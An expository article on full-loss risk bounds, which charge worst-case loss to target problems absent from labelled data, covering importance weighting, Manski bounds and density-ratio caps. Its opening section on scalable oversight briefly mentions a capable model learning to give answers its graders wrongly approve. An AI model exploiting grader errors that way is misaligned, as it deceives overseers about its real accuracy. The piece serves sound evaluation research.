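# Worst-case risk bounds that charge full loss to target mass outside the training support

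## The problem: reliable labels for easy problems, none for some hard ones

A risk bound is an upper limit on how often, or how badly, a machine learning model errs on a stated population of problems. Researchers usually compute it from labelled examples, which are problems with trusted correct answers, and assume that these examples resemble the problems the model will be used on. The full-loss bound relaxes this assumption. When the population includes kinds of problem that never occur among the labelled examples, the bound counts every problem of those kinds as a complete failure.

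Suppose a school wants an AI model to answer its pupils' mathematics questions, and wants to know what share of all those questions the model will get wrong. The teachers can mark arithmetic, linear equations and quadratics quickly and almost without mistakes, so they know how often the model gets those wrong. But pupils also bring in olympiad problems, which nobody on the staff can mark with any confidence, so the school has no marks for those.

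### Why the hard problems lack labels

Hard problems are short of labels more or less by definition. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines hardness by people's ability to label a problem correctly, and measures it with things like school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. It cites a finding that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong, even though all the problems have objective answers. According to the AI company Anthropic, as work reaches the frontier of human knowledge, experts disagree, expert time and experiments cost too much, and overseers make systematic mistakes. The systematic mistakes are the worst of these problems, because a capable model can learn to give the answers that its graders wrongly approve.

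Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. One response is to train on the unreliable labels anyway and hope that the model ends up better than its teacher (weak-to-strong generalization). Another is to train only on problems that people can label well and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones (easy-to-hard generalization). *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes the two by the supervision people can give on the hard tasks, which is unreliable in the weak-to-strong case and possibly absent in the easy-to-hard case. The full-loss bound applies to the easy-to-hard case, which also covers a school that could get marks for olympiad problems but discards them because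 it distrusts them.

If accuracy on problems people can grade carries over to problems they can't, people can get good work on tasks they cannot check without having rewarded wrong answers that looked right. Otherwise, they may discover the failure late, because hard problems that lack reliable labels are missing from both the training data and the test set.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this second point about AI safety research itself. They discuss tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. A trainer might substitute a task that is easier to score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if nobody can evaluate the original task, nobody can directly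 measure how well skill at the substitute transfers to it.

"Hard" here means hard for people to grade, and such problems may or may not be hard for the model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from the results of thousands of language models and found that these estimates mostly correlated weakly, or not at all, with human measures such as grade level. So teachers' inability to mark olympiad problems is not, by itself, evidence about whether the model can solve them.

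### Source, target and risk

The *source distribution*, P, is the mix of problems that have reliable labels. The *target distribution*, Q, is the mix of problems people will use the model on. In the school, P is the marked homework and Q is whatever pupils ask. The numbers below are invented.

| Problem type | Share of source (P) | Share of target (Q) | Model's error rate | Q ÷ P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
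| Arithmetic | 60% | 20% | 1% | 1/3 |
| Linear equations | 30% | 30% | 4% | 1 |
| Quadratics | 10% | 40% | 9% | 4 |
| Olympiad problems | 0% | 10% | unknown | undefined |

The *loss* is the penalty for the model's answer to one problem. The *loss cap*, M, is the largest loss that one problem can incur. If answers are marked only right or wrong, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so M = 1. If teachers gave each answer up to five marks and the loss were the number of marks lost, M would be 5. Some losses, such as the squared distance between a numerical answer and the true one, can grow without limit, so there is no maximum loss to charge.

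*Risk* is average loss over a distribution. Let h be the model, x a problem, y its correct answer and ℓ the loss. The source risk is the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over problems from P, and the target risk, R_Q(h), is the same average over problems from Q. The school wants to know the target risk. Its source risk is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.027, or 2.7 errors per hundred homework problems.

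The *support* of a distribution is the set of problem types to which it gives positive probability. The support of P consists of arithmetic, linear equations and quadratics, and the support of Q also includes olympiad problems. *Overlap* is the condition that every type occurring in the target also occurs in the source. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists its names as absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. Overlap fails for the school because olympiad problems occur only in the target. The *covered region* is the first three rows of the table. The *uncovered mass*, q, is the probability under the target of problems outside the source's support, which is 0.10 here.

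Another important assumption is *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of problems changes between source and target but the correct answer to each problem stays the same. For example, seven times eight is 56 in both homework and an examination. The assumption can fail even in school mathematics. The expected answer to "solve x² = −4" is "no solution" in a course that covers only real numbers, but ±2i in one that includes complex numbers. If a school marked homework by the first convention and examinations by the second, the correct answer would differ between them, and adjusting the mix of problems would not fix that.

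### Reweighting the labelled problems

The source risk of 0.027 is too rosy, and part of the reason is that homework contains so few quadratics. Importance weighting corrects for this. Each labelled problem counts in proportion to how much more common its type is in the target than in the source, so a marked quadratic counts four times and a marked sum counts a third. The factor is the *density ratio*, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and under covariate shift and overlap

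$$R_Q(h) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\,w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,\big].$$

E_P is the average over the source. Kimura and Hino (2024) explain why the weighting works in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Averaging over the source multiplies each problem's loss by P(x), and the weight multiplies it by Q(x)/P(x), so P(x) cancels and leaves an average over the target's mix. The answers in that average still come from the source, but covariate shift allows the target's answers to replace them.

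The correction can matter a lot. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) fitted straight lines to a curve, with training points clustered around 1 and test points around 2. They used held-out training points to choose among versions of the fitting method. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 when they chose by ordinary held-out error and 0.077 when they chose by reweighted error. The best possible choice would have given 0.069. Their proof that the reweighted estimate is almost unbiased puts no condition on the model or the loss, but it assumes that the density ratio is finite and known. In a footnote, they call their problem "weak" extrapolation, into regions with only a few training samples, and distinguish it from prediction in regions with none.

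### Where reweighting stops

The training set has no marked olympiad problems, so their weight would be 0.10 divided by 0, which is undefined. Choosing a very large weight instead wouldn't help, because there is no marked olympiad problem whose loss it could multiply.

The failure is also silent. A teacher who applies the formula to the homework never meets the division by zero, since no homework problem triggers it. The sum comes out as 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.05, which looks like a target risk but is only the covered region's contribution to it. The one visible symptom is that the weights average 0.9 over the source when they ought to average 1. The missing tenth is the olympiad problems. (In practice people estimate the weights, often rescaling them to average 1, and then the symptom disappears too.)

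More homework would let us estimate the 0.05 more precisely, but it would not change the last row of the table. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) calls importance weighting "inapplicable" where the source does not cover the target, and illustrates the problem with a small example. Points lie in a square, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Labelled examples come only from the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target consists of the other two. A height rule answers 1 for points in the upper half and 0 for the rest, while a side rule answers 1 for points in the left half and 0 for the rest. Both rules fit every labelled example, but on the target the height rule makes no errors and the side rule gets every point wrong. Someone with only the labelled examples and many unlabelled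 target points could not tell which rule was correct.

Covariate shift does not imply that the unseen problems behave like their neighbours. That is an extra assumption. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, alternate source and target points along a line, with each source point right beside a target point. Every source point is labelled 0 and every target point 1. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point belongs to both distributions, so none can change its label. In the version they draw, with six points of each kind, any cutoff rule (answer 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it) that fits all the source points gets at least five of the six target points wrong.

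We can't check covariate shift on the uncovered types by comparing labels, either. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains in measure-theoretic terms that the source has no uniquely determined labelling rule outside its support, so the average difference between source and target labels there cannot be estimated from data.

### Charging the worst case

What the school can still do is report a range. If the model solved every olympiad problem, the target risk would be the 0.05 from the covered region. If it failed them all, the risk would be higher by the full 0.10. Reporting the values consistent with the data, when the data cannot fix a single one, goes by the name *partial identification*, and the upper end of the range is the *full-loss bound*:

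$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\,w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,\big]+qM \;=\; 0.05+0.10\times 1 \;=\; 0.15.$$

The derivation assumes that every unseen loss takes its worst possible value. Johansson and colleagues prove a more general inequality of the same kind, which also adds a penalty where the source has little mass but not zero.

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Researchers who estimate the effect of a medical treatment face the same problem when some kinds of patients always or never receive it, because the data then include no similar patients to compare them with. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) splits the population into a part where overlap lets researchers identify the effect from the data and a part where it uses worst-case limits, and presents the result as a generalisation of bounds that Charles Manski published in 1990. This method too requires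 outcomes with a known cap.

At the extreme the bound is *vacuous*, meaning no lower than a bound anyone could state without data. If pupils asked only olympiad questions, q would be 1 and the bound would be M, which here is an error rate of 100%. Every teacher knew before marking anything that the model's error rate could not be higher than that.

In less extreme cases, whether a figure like 0.15 is useful depends first on how large q really is. The school can count olympiad problems, but most collections of test questions are not sorted into types. Somebody has to decide whether a quadratic with awkward coefficients is the same type of problem as one that factorises neatly, and q depends on that decision.

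The bound counts every olympiad problem as wrong, which can be pessimistic. A model that solved nine in ten of them would have a target risk of 0.06, well under half the bound. Experiments that train models on easy problems and test them on harder ones give some idea of how often models do that well, but they require labels for the hard problems, which the school does not have.

With a worst-case bound of 0.15, a school that tolerates 20 errors in a hundred can use the model, but one that tolerates only 10 cannot, even if the true figure is 6. The second school can find someone to mark olympiad problems, keep the model away from those problems, or defend some assumption about how the model behaves on them. People who oversee AI systems face the same choices, often with a much lower tolerance and a q that nobody has measured.

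## Deriving the bound by filling in the unseen losses with the worst value

A second invented example, harder than the school's, shows the derivation better. Suppose an examination board sorts problems into five levels of difficulty. Its markers are reliable only on levels 1 to 3, so only those levels have labels. The board wants to know a model's error rate on an examination that draws on all five.

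| Level | Share of target | Model's error rate | Contribution to target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 15% | 6% | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 30% | unknown | 0 to 30 points |
| 5 | 20% | unknown | 0 to 20 points |

### Splitting the risk in two

Let L(x) be the model's average loss on problems of type x, where a type is now a level. The target risk is the sum of Q(x)L(x) over all types. We can add up the covered types first and the uncovered ones afterwards:

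$$R_Q(h)\;=\;\underbrace{\sum_{x:\,P(x)>0}Q(x)\,L(x)}_{R_{\text{cov}}}\;+\;\sum_{x:\,P(x)=0}Q(x)\,L(x).$$

Markers can measure every L(x) in the first sum if covariate shift holds and the level 3 problems in the examination resemble the labelled level 3 problems. A level with only a few labelled problems also counts as covered, though its error rate would be a rough estimate. The first sum is the reweighted source average, written out type by type. For the board, it is 0.004 + 0.009 + 0.025 = 0.038.

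The labels give no value for any L(x) in the second sum. But a loss cannot be lower than 0 or higher than M, and the shares in the second sum add up to q, so the whole sum lies between 0 and qM. Therefore

$$R_{\text{cov}}\;\le\;R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_{\text{cov}}+qM.$$

With q = 0.5 and M = 1, the board's interval runs from 3.8% to 53.8%.

R_cov is the number of errors on covered problems as a share of all problems. It is easy to confuse with the error rate on covered problems alone, which for levels 1 to 3 is 0.038 ÷ 0.5 = 7.6%. Adding q to that rate instead of to R_cov gives 57.6%, which is still a valid upper limit but higher than necessary.

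### Both ends of the interval are possible

A correct interval can still be wider than the evidence requires. To show that this one isn't, we need, for each end, a scenario that produces that value and fits everything the board has observed: labelled problems from the source, unlabelled problems from the target, and the model's answers to both.

Suppose the model's answers to the problems at levels 4 and 5 are all correct in world A and all wrong in world B, and the two worlds agree on levels 1 to 3. The labelled data are the same in both worlds because they contain nothing from levels 4 and 5, and the unlabelled data are the same because the worlds differ only in their correct answers. Covariate shift also holds in both, because no problem has one answer in the source and another in the target. Yet the target risk is 3.8% in world A and 53.8% in world B, and worlds in which the model gets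 only some of the hard problems right cover the range between.

Any calculation on the board's data will give the same result in world A as in world B. So a method whose upper limit always holds can't return a limit below 53.8% here. The interval is *sharp*, meaning that every value in it is consistent with the data and the assumptions.

A mathematics problem has only one correct answer, so at most one of these worlds is mathematically possible, but the argument depends on the board being unable to tell which. If the board could rule out world B, for example by substituting some olympiad answers back into the problem to check them, it would know something about the hard problems that the derivation doesn't use.

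Sharpness also requires that some possible true answer would give the model the full loss M. Right-or-wrong marking guarantees this as long as each problem has at least two possible answers, but other losses may not. Suppose the true answer is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared distance from it. The maximum loss M is 1, but a model that answers 0.5 can never lose more than 0.25. The full-loss bound is then true but loose, and the board could tighten it by using the largest possible loss for each of the model's answers instead of M.

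The square that Johansson and colleagues use to illustrate failed overlap is the same argument with q = 1. Keep the height rule as the model and let each rule take a turn as the truth. The same labelled points then fit a target error of 0 and a target error of 1, which are the two ends of the interval. (The example as printed has a slip. It uses the same threshold for both rules, but the side rule has to point the other way to fit the labelled points.)

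Their example satisfies a stronger condition than covariate shift. Many methods for adapting a model to a new population search for a feature of the problems that has the same distribution in source and target and predicts the source labels. Height is such a feature, and it determines the correct label everywhere. But horizontal position also has the same distribution in both and predicts every source label just as well, so these criteria don't distinguish it from height.

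### More labels for the same levels

With 100 marked problems at each of levels 1 to 3, chance could easily move the board's estimate of 3.8% by 1.7 points in either direction. With 10,000 at each level, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points. The interval is 50 points wide in both cases, because its width, qM, doesn't depend on the number of labels. More unlabelled examination problems would help the board estimate q, but they wouldn't make q smaller.

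Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates two reasons why a researcher may be unable to answer a question. The sample may be too small, which is a statistical problem, or even an unlimited sample of the kind available may not be enough, which is an identification problem. The board's problem is mostly one of identification and only slightly statistical.

The board's labels are consistent with many different target risks. The error rates at levels 1 to 3 are 4, 6 and 10%. If levels 4 and 5 had the same error rate as the covered levels combined, the target risk would be 7.6%. If errors kept rising by 3 points a level, the average rise so far, it would be 10.9%. If the rises kept doubling, as they did from 2 points to 4, it would be 16%. The labels also don't rule out the model collapsing at level 4. Assuming that error changes smoothly with difficulty would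 rule this out only if the board also knew how fast error can change.

Manski points out that testing can show a researcher that a model of the data is wrong where there are observations, but if it is wrong only where there are none, the failure is "inherently not detectable". The researcher can judge which extrapolation is more plausible, or collect data at a point where the extrapolations disagree.

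For the board, the second option means finding someone who can mark level 4, which would cut q from 0.5 to 0.2. If the model got 20% of level 4 wrong, the interval would run from 9.8% to 29.8%. The lower end would rise because the board would have found errors it had no evidence of before, but the upper end would fall by 24 points, which no number of extra level 3 labels could achieve.

Prior knowledge about the correct answers is also not guaranteed to make up for the missing labels, even if only a few rules could be generating those answers and the learner sees many easy examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. Suppose there are infinitely many yes-or-no problems, and the learner knows that the correct answers follow one of three rules. At least two of the rules must agree on each problem, because there are only two possible answers, so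 some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many problems. If the labelled examples come only from the problems on which that pair agrees, the learner cannot tell the two rules apart, however many examples it sees.

The target in the theorem gives every problem some probability, so the problems on which the two rules disagree have a positive total probability, m. Any model the learner produces contradicts at least one of the rules on each of those problems, so its error rates under the two rules add up to at least m, and at least one of them is m/2 or more. This gives the theorem that, for a badly placed source, at every sample size, there is a rule under which the learner's error exceeds a fixed threshold at least half the time.

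Yang and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of rules, this cannot happen if the source gives every problem some probability, because enough examples then bring the error arbitrarily low with probability arbitrarily close to 1. So a short list of candidate rules can help a great deal, but only when the labelled region includes problems on which the candidates differ. Their paper also contains the simplest form of the full-loss bound, which is the board's upper limit with R_cov = 0. If a learner reproduces every label in the region it has observed, its error is at most the target mass outside that region.

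### A learner that guesses can guarantee less loss

Ben-David and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result with an explicit error bound. They construct two labellings that agree on the whole source and are opposite on the whole target, so any model's target errors under the two labellings sum to 1. Therefore, for every learner and any number of labelled source and unlabelled target examples, one of the two labellings produces a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

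They prove this for two cases, both with covariate shift. In the first, some simple rule would do well on both source and target. In the second, simple rules can hardly distinguish the unlabelled source from the unlabelled target. Neither condition alone is enough for the learner to succeed, although earlier work had shown that the two together are.

With q = 1, the full-loss bound gives a worst-case error of 1, whereas this theorem guarantees only that some labelling forces an error of 1/2. These results are consistent. The full-loss bound applies to a model whose answers are already fixed, and some labelling makes all of those answers wrong. The theorem covers every possible learner, including one that answers each yes-or-no question by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time on average whichever answer is correct.

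The general version has K possible answers to each uncovered problem. Suppose the learner gives answer k with probability p_k. If k is the correct answer, the expected loss is 1 − p_k, so the worst case is the answer to which the learner gives the least probability. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest of them is at most 1/K. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, and a learner achieves exactly that by giving all K answers equal weight. Over the uncovered mass, the lowest loss anyone can guarantee is

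$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\,q.$$

If the board's examination is multiple choice with four options, this comes to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the limit on total risk falls from 53.8% to 41.3%. For true-or-false questions, it falls to 28.8%. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the limit barely changes.

The board cannot claim the lower figure for its existing model just because the questions have four options. A model with a consistent misconception can get every question wrong, as the side rule does in the square when the height rule is true. A language model that picks its answers partly at random can do almost as badly, since it may give the correct answer a probability close to zero. To get the guarantee, the board would have to discard the model's answers at levels 4 and 5 and guess uniformly at random instead. Its expected error there would then be exactly 75%, and it would lose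 any skill the model had on hard problems. The guesses also have to be fresh, because once somebody has written them down they are fixed, and some set of correct answers contradicts them all.

The full charge of q is therefore the right one for checking an existing model. Designers can use the smaller charge to find the best guarantee any system could offer on these problems if its builders cared only about the worst case.

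### Survey statisticians and Manski's bounds

Survey researchers also face this problem, because people who don't answer a questionnaire may differ from those who do. For a yes-or-no question, they can count every missing answer as "no", then as "yes", and report both results. Birnbaum and Sirken worked out worst-case limits of this kind in 1950, as did Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey in 1954. Cochran still included such intervals in his survey sampling textbook in 1977, but conceded that they might be too wide to be of much practical use.

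The economist Charles Manski made the idea a starting point for analysis. His *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988) illustrates it with a study of homelessness by Irving Piliavin and Michael Sosin. Interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had homes. The share of all 106 men with homes was therefore between 20% (21 men), if none of the 42 missing men had found a home, and 59% (63 men), if all of them had. Of 31 women, the interviewers found 14 again, and 3 of those had homes, which gives an interval from 10% to 65%.

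Among the people the interviewers found, 33% of the men and 21% of the women had homes, which looks like a difference between the sexes. The intervals give no support for it, since the men's lies entirely inside the women's. (The samples are also tiny, as Manski warns.)

The missing men correspond to the board's levels 4 and 5, except that the interviewers lost some people of every description, whereas the board lacks labels for entire levels. In his 1992 paper, Manski treats these as separate problems, selection and extrapolation, and extrapolation is the one that covariate shift doesn't solve. For an average over the whole population, though, the worst-case arithmetic is the same in both cases, a known part plus an unknown part that lies between two limits.

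In the abstract of the journal version, Manski (1989) presented the use of a known cap on outcomes as new. That was fair for economists' research on missing outcomes, but survey statisticians had been using the method for yes-or-no outcomes for decades. Manski offered several explanations for economists' delay, including that they were used to looking for a single value, thought bounds were uninformative, and spent much of their time on wages, which have no obvious maximum. If one missing person could earn any amount, the average wage could be any amount too, so the method gives no bound.

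A loss without a cap causes the same trouble. Manski avoids it by bounding the share of cases above a chosen threshold instead of the average. The data limit this share even when they don't limit the average, because each case either exceeds the threshold or doesn't. For example, a board that cannot bound the average size of a model's numerical errors can still bound how often the model is off by more than 1%. The loss is then 0 or 1, so M is 1 again.

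Whether Cochran's complaint was justified depends on q, the missing share. The width of the interval is q multiplied by the range of possible outcomes, so a researcher can calculate it before seeing any answers. An interval 2 points wide might settle a question that a 50-point interval leaves open. Horowitz and Manski (1995) observe that, except in special cases, getting a single figure instead of an interval from a survey with missing answers requires untestable assumptions about the missing people.

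### Why the bound on a treatment effect always has width 1

Manski's 1990 bounds on the effect of a treatment look much less useful than the bound on an average. A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, and each has its own missing part. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the interval is therefore always 1 wide, however large the study.

Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, sets out the calculation using Manski and Daniel Nagin's data on 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah. Courts sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 77% of that group reoffended within two years. Of the other 89%, 59% reoffended. If every offender had gone to residential treatment, the 11% who did go would contribute 0.11 × 0.77 = 0.085 to the reoffending rate. How many of the other 89% would have reoffended after treatment is unknown, so the rate lies between 0.085 and 0.975. If none had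 gone, the 89% who did not go would contribute 0.89 × 0.59 = 0.525, and the outcomes of the other 11% would be unknown, so the rate lies between 0.525 and 0.635.

The effect of treatment is the first rate minus the second, so it lies between 0.085 − 0.635 = −0.55 and 0.975 − 0.525 = 0.45. (Tabarrok gives −0.56 and 0.44, presumably from unrounded figures.) The widths of the two rates' ranges, 0.89 and 0.11, always add up to 1, because everyone whose outcome is missing from one average appears in the other. Without data the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range.

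The interval also always includes zero. Nobody sees what would have happened to an offender under the other sentence, so the data can't rule out that each offender's outcome would have been the same under either sentence.

Assumptions can narrow the interval a great deal, but here different assumptions lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that the judicial district affects which sentence an offender gets but not how well treatment works. For juveniles with one earlier referral, residential treatment then raises reoffending by 7 to 19 points if judges choose whichever sentence is likelier to prevent reoffending, but lowers it by 8 to 59 points if judges send the highest-risk offenders to residential treatment. Both results come from the same records, and Tabarrok concludes that they depend much more on the assumptions about judges than on the data.

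The full-loss bound avoids the fixed width of 1 because target risk is a single average with one missing part, of size q. The problem returns when comparing two models. If the board computes an interval for each model and subtracts one from the other, the interval for the difference has width 2q, which is 100 points in the board's case.

But the board, unlike the Utah researchers, can run both models on every problem. Where the two give the same answer, their losses cancel, whatever the correct answer is. Among the uncovered problems, only those on which the models disagree can affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of the problems at levels 4 and 5, which is 10% of the target. Those problems can shift the comparison by at most 10 points either way. A rival model whose errors at levels 1 to 3 contributed 15 points of target risk, against the first model's 3.8, would then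 be worse overall, and the board could conclude this without any labels for the hard problems.

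## When hard problems are rare in the training data instead of absent

Suppose the examination board's markers label a few level 4 problems. The source is now 40% level 1, 35% level 2, 24% level 3 and 1% level 4, and still has no level 5 problems. Its support now includes level 4, so the uncovered mass q falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

But q would fall just as far if only one source problem in ten thousand came from level 4. The density ratio there would be 3,000, and a sample of 1,000 labelled problems would have a 90% chance of containing no level 4 problem. The reweighted average would then be about 3.8%, as if the model never made a mistake at level 4. If the sample contained one level 4 problem and the model got it wrong, that error would add 300 percentage points. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but the board could not use the estimate from any single sample.

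Classifying each level as either covered or uncovered is therefore too crude when data is finite. The board needs a bound that credits level 4 according to how much evidence there is about it.

### A threshold on the source's density

Johansson and colleagues set the threshold for source density at a small positive value, ε, instead of at zero. Where the density is at least ε, labelled problems get their usual weight, Q(x)/P(x). Where it is lower, they get a weight of 1, and the bound adds a penalty for the target mass that this weighting leaves out.

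To derive the charge, take the types below the threshold and split their target mass into a part that matches the source and a remainder:

$$\sum_{P(x)<\varepsilon}Q(x)L(x)\;=\;\sum_{P(x)<\varepsilon}P(x)L(x)\;+\;\sum_{P(x)<\varepsilon}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)L(x).$$

The first sum on the right is what the labelled problems contribute at weight 1. In the second, any type that is more common in the source than in the target contributes a negative amount or nothing, so dropping it can't lower the total. For the remaining types, L(x) is at most M. Writing w_ε for the weights, this gives

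$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[w_\varepsilon(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]+M\,d_\varepsilon,\qquad d_\varepsilon=\sum_{P(x)<\varepsilon,\;Q(x)\ge P(x)}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big).$$

Johansson and colleagues call d_ε the *support sufficiency divergence*. (Their theorem has a further term for information lost when a description lumps different problems together.)

Suppose the model gets 20% of level 4 problems wrong. With ε at 5%, levels 4 and 5 are both below the threshold, so d_ε is 0.29 + 0.20 = 0.49 and the bound is 53.0%. With ε at 0.5%, only level 5 is below it, so d_ε is 0.20 and the bound is 29.8%.

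The divergence's two arguments are easy to put in the wrong order because the paper prints them one way in a lemma and the opposite way in the theorem that follows from it. The proofs in the appendix show that the bound charges for target mass in excess of source mass where the source is thin. The opposite order would charge for source mass in excess of target mass where the target is thin. Every level makes up at least 5% of the board's examination, so with ε at 5% that charge would be zero, and the supposed upper limit would be 4.0% even for a model that failed every problem at level 5.

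Johansson and colleagues illustrate the divergence with two pairs of distributions. The source covers the whole target in Problem A but misses a good part of it in Problem B. The maximum mean discrepancy, a popular measure of distance between distributions, is smaller for Problem B, even though only Problem A gives a learner enough information to find the right answers. The support sufficiency divergence at ε = 0.2 is 0 for Problem A and 0.33 for Problem B, so with right-or-wrong marking it would add nothing to the bound for Problem A and 33 points for Problem B.

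A weakness of the threshold is that it depends on how finely the board sorts its problems. Suppose the board divides level 4 equally into algebra, geometry and number theory. Each third now makes up 0.33% of the source, which is below a threshold of 0.5%, so d_ε rises from 0.20 to 0.49 even though the labelled problems haven't changed. On a continuous scale, even a change of units would move densities across the threshold.

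### A cap on the weights

The density ratio doesn't have this weakness. It is 30 for level 4 as a whole and 30 for each of the thirds. So we can cap the ratio instead of putting a threshold on the density. Choose a largest permitted weight, B, and split the target mass of every type into the part that capped weights can reproduce and the part left over:

$$Q(x)\;=\;\min\big(Q(x),\,B\,P(x)\big)\;+\;\max\big(Q(x)-B\,P(x),\,0\big).$$

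Multiply both sides by L(x) and add up over types. The first part becomes a source average with weights min(w, B). In the second part, replace L(x) by M, as before:

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(w(x),B)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]+M\,r_B,\qquad r_B=\sum_x\max\big(Q(x)-B\,P(x),\,0\big).$$

The residual mass, r_B, is the amount by which the target exceeds B times the source. For the board, again with a 20% error rate at level 4, the numbers are:

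| Cap B | Weighted source errors | Residual mass r_B | Upper limit on target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.40 | 45.8% |
| 30 | 9.8% | 0.20 | 29.8% |

At B = 1, the residual is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the types that are more common in the target than in the source, which is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. As B grows, the residual eventually reaches zero for every type with some source probability, but for a type with none it always equals the type's full target mass. The total residual therefore approaches q, and the full-loss bound is the case where B is unlimited.

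Total variation can be a poor guide to whether the labels are adequate. Suppose the source contains the ten handwritten digits in equal shares, and the target contains only seven of them, also in equal shares. The total variation distance is 0.3, so a bound based on it adds 30 points. But labels exist for every digit in the target, and a cap of 1.43 is enough to bring the residual to zero.

Johansson and colleagues trained neural networks on labelled digits while pushing them to represent source and target images alike, a common way to reduce the distance between distributions. As they removed more digits from the target, the networks did steadily worse, although the source still covered all the digits that remained.

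If the board knew every error rate exactly, it would always choose the largest B, because raising the cap lets the bound use the measured loss for some target mass instead of M, and the measured loss can't be higher. Sampling error is the only reason to choose a smaller B.

### Sampling error

Suppose the board has 1,000 labelled problems, ten of them from level 4, and the model got two of those ten wrong. Each level 4 problem has a weight of 30, so one more error would raise the estimate by 3 percentage points.

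A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin for error that depends only on the number of labelled problems, n, and the largest value that one of them can contribute. With 95% confidence, the true weighted average exceeds the observed one by no more than

$$B\,M\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For the board, this is 3.9 points at B = 1, 39 points at B = 10 and 116 points at B = 30. Adding it reverses the order of the table. The upper limit becomes 57.8% at B = 1, 84.5% at B = 10 and more than 100% at B = 30.

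The margin is that large because the inequality allows for every labelled problem to have a weight of 30, but only one in a hundred does. The board can get a much tighter bound by treating level 4 separately. If the model's true error rate there were 51%, the chance of seeing two errors or fewer in ten problems would be 5%, so 51% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Level 4 then contributes at most 0.30 × 0.51, or about 15 points, instead of the 30 it contributed when it had no labels. With the observed error rates for levels 1 to 3 and full loss for level 5, the total is 39%.

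That total doesn't include sampling error at levels 1 to 3. For 95% confidence in the total, the board can split the allowed 5% chance of error equally between level 4 and the easier levels. The limit for level 4 then rises to 56%, the easier levels gain about a point, and the total becomes about 41.5%. This is still about 12 points below the 53.8% that the board had to report without level 4 labels.

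The same calculation shows how the upper limit on the error rate at level 4 falls as labels arrive. With no labels, the limit is 100%, which is the worst-case assumption. One problem answered correctly lowers it to 95%, two errors in ten to 51%, and twenty errors in a hundred to 28%. The source has no level 5 problems, so sampling more from it leaves the limit at that level at 100%. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) states that the corresponding limit on what anyone can certify has "no role for sample sizes".

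When problems fall into a handful of types, the board hardly needs a cap. An upper limit on an error rate can't exceed 100%, so using the few available labels gives a bound no worse than ignoring them, apart from a slight loosening because the confidence is spread over more statements. Caps are useful when almost every problem is its own type, as with free-text questions, because there is then nothing to count within a type.

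All this assumes that the ten labelled problems are a fair sample of level 4. They may not be, since markers might have managed to label them only because they were easier than the rest.

The uncovered mass, q, needs a confidence limit too, unless the board sets the examination and knows its composition. Once the board has fixed which types count as covered, it can estimate q from the share of unlabelled target problems that fall outside them. If 20 out of 100 problems fall outside, the 95% upper limit on q is about 28%. If 200 out of 1,000 do, it is about 22%. If none of 1,000 do, it is 0.3%.

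The board may use the labelled source problems to choose the region, but it must not use the target problems it later counts, since it could draw the boundary around them and report a q close to zero.

### Weights without a maximum

The largest finite weight in the board's example is 30. On a continuous scale, the density ratio can grow without limit even when the source covers the whole target. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, describe a source spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log x, which goes to infinity as x approaches 0. This has little effect on a capped bound because the residual mass at a cap of B is e^(−B), so a cap of 5 leaves a charge of only 0.7 points.

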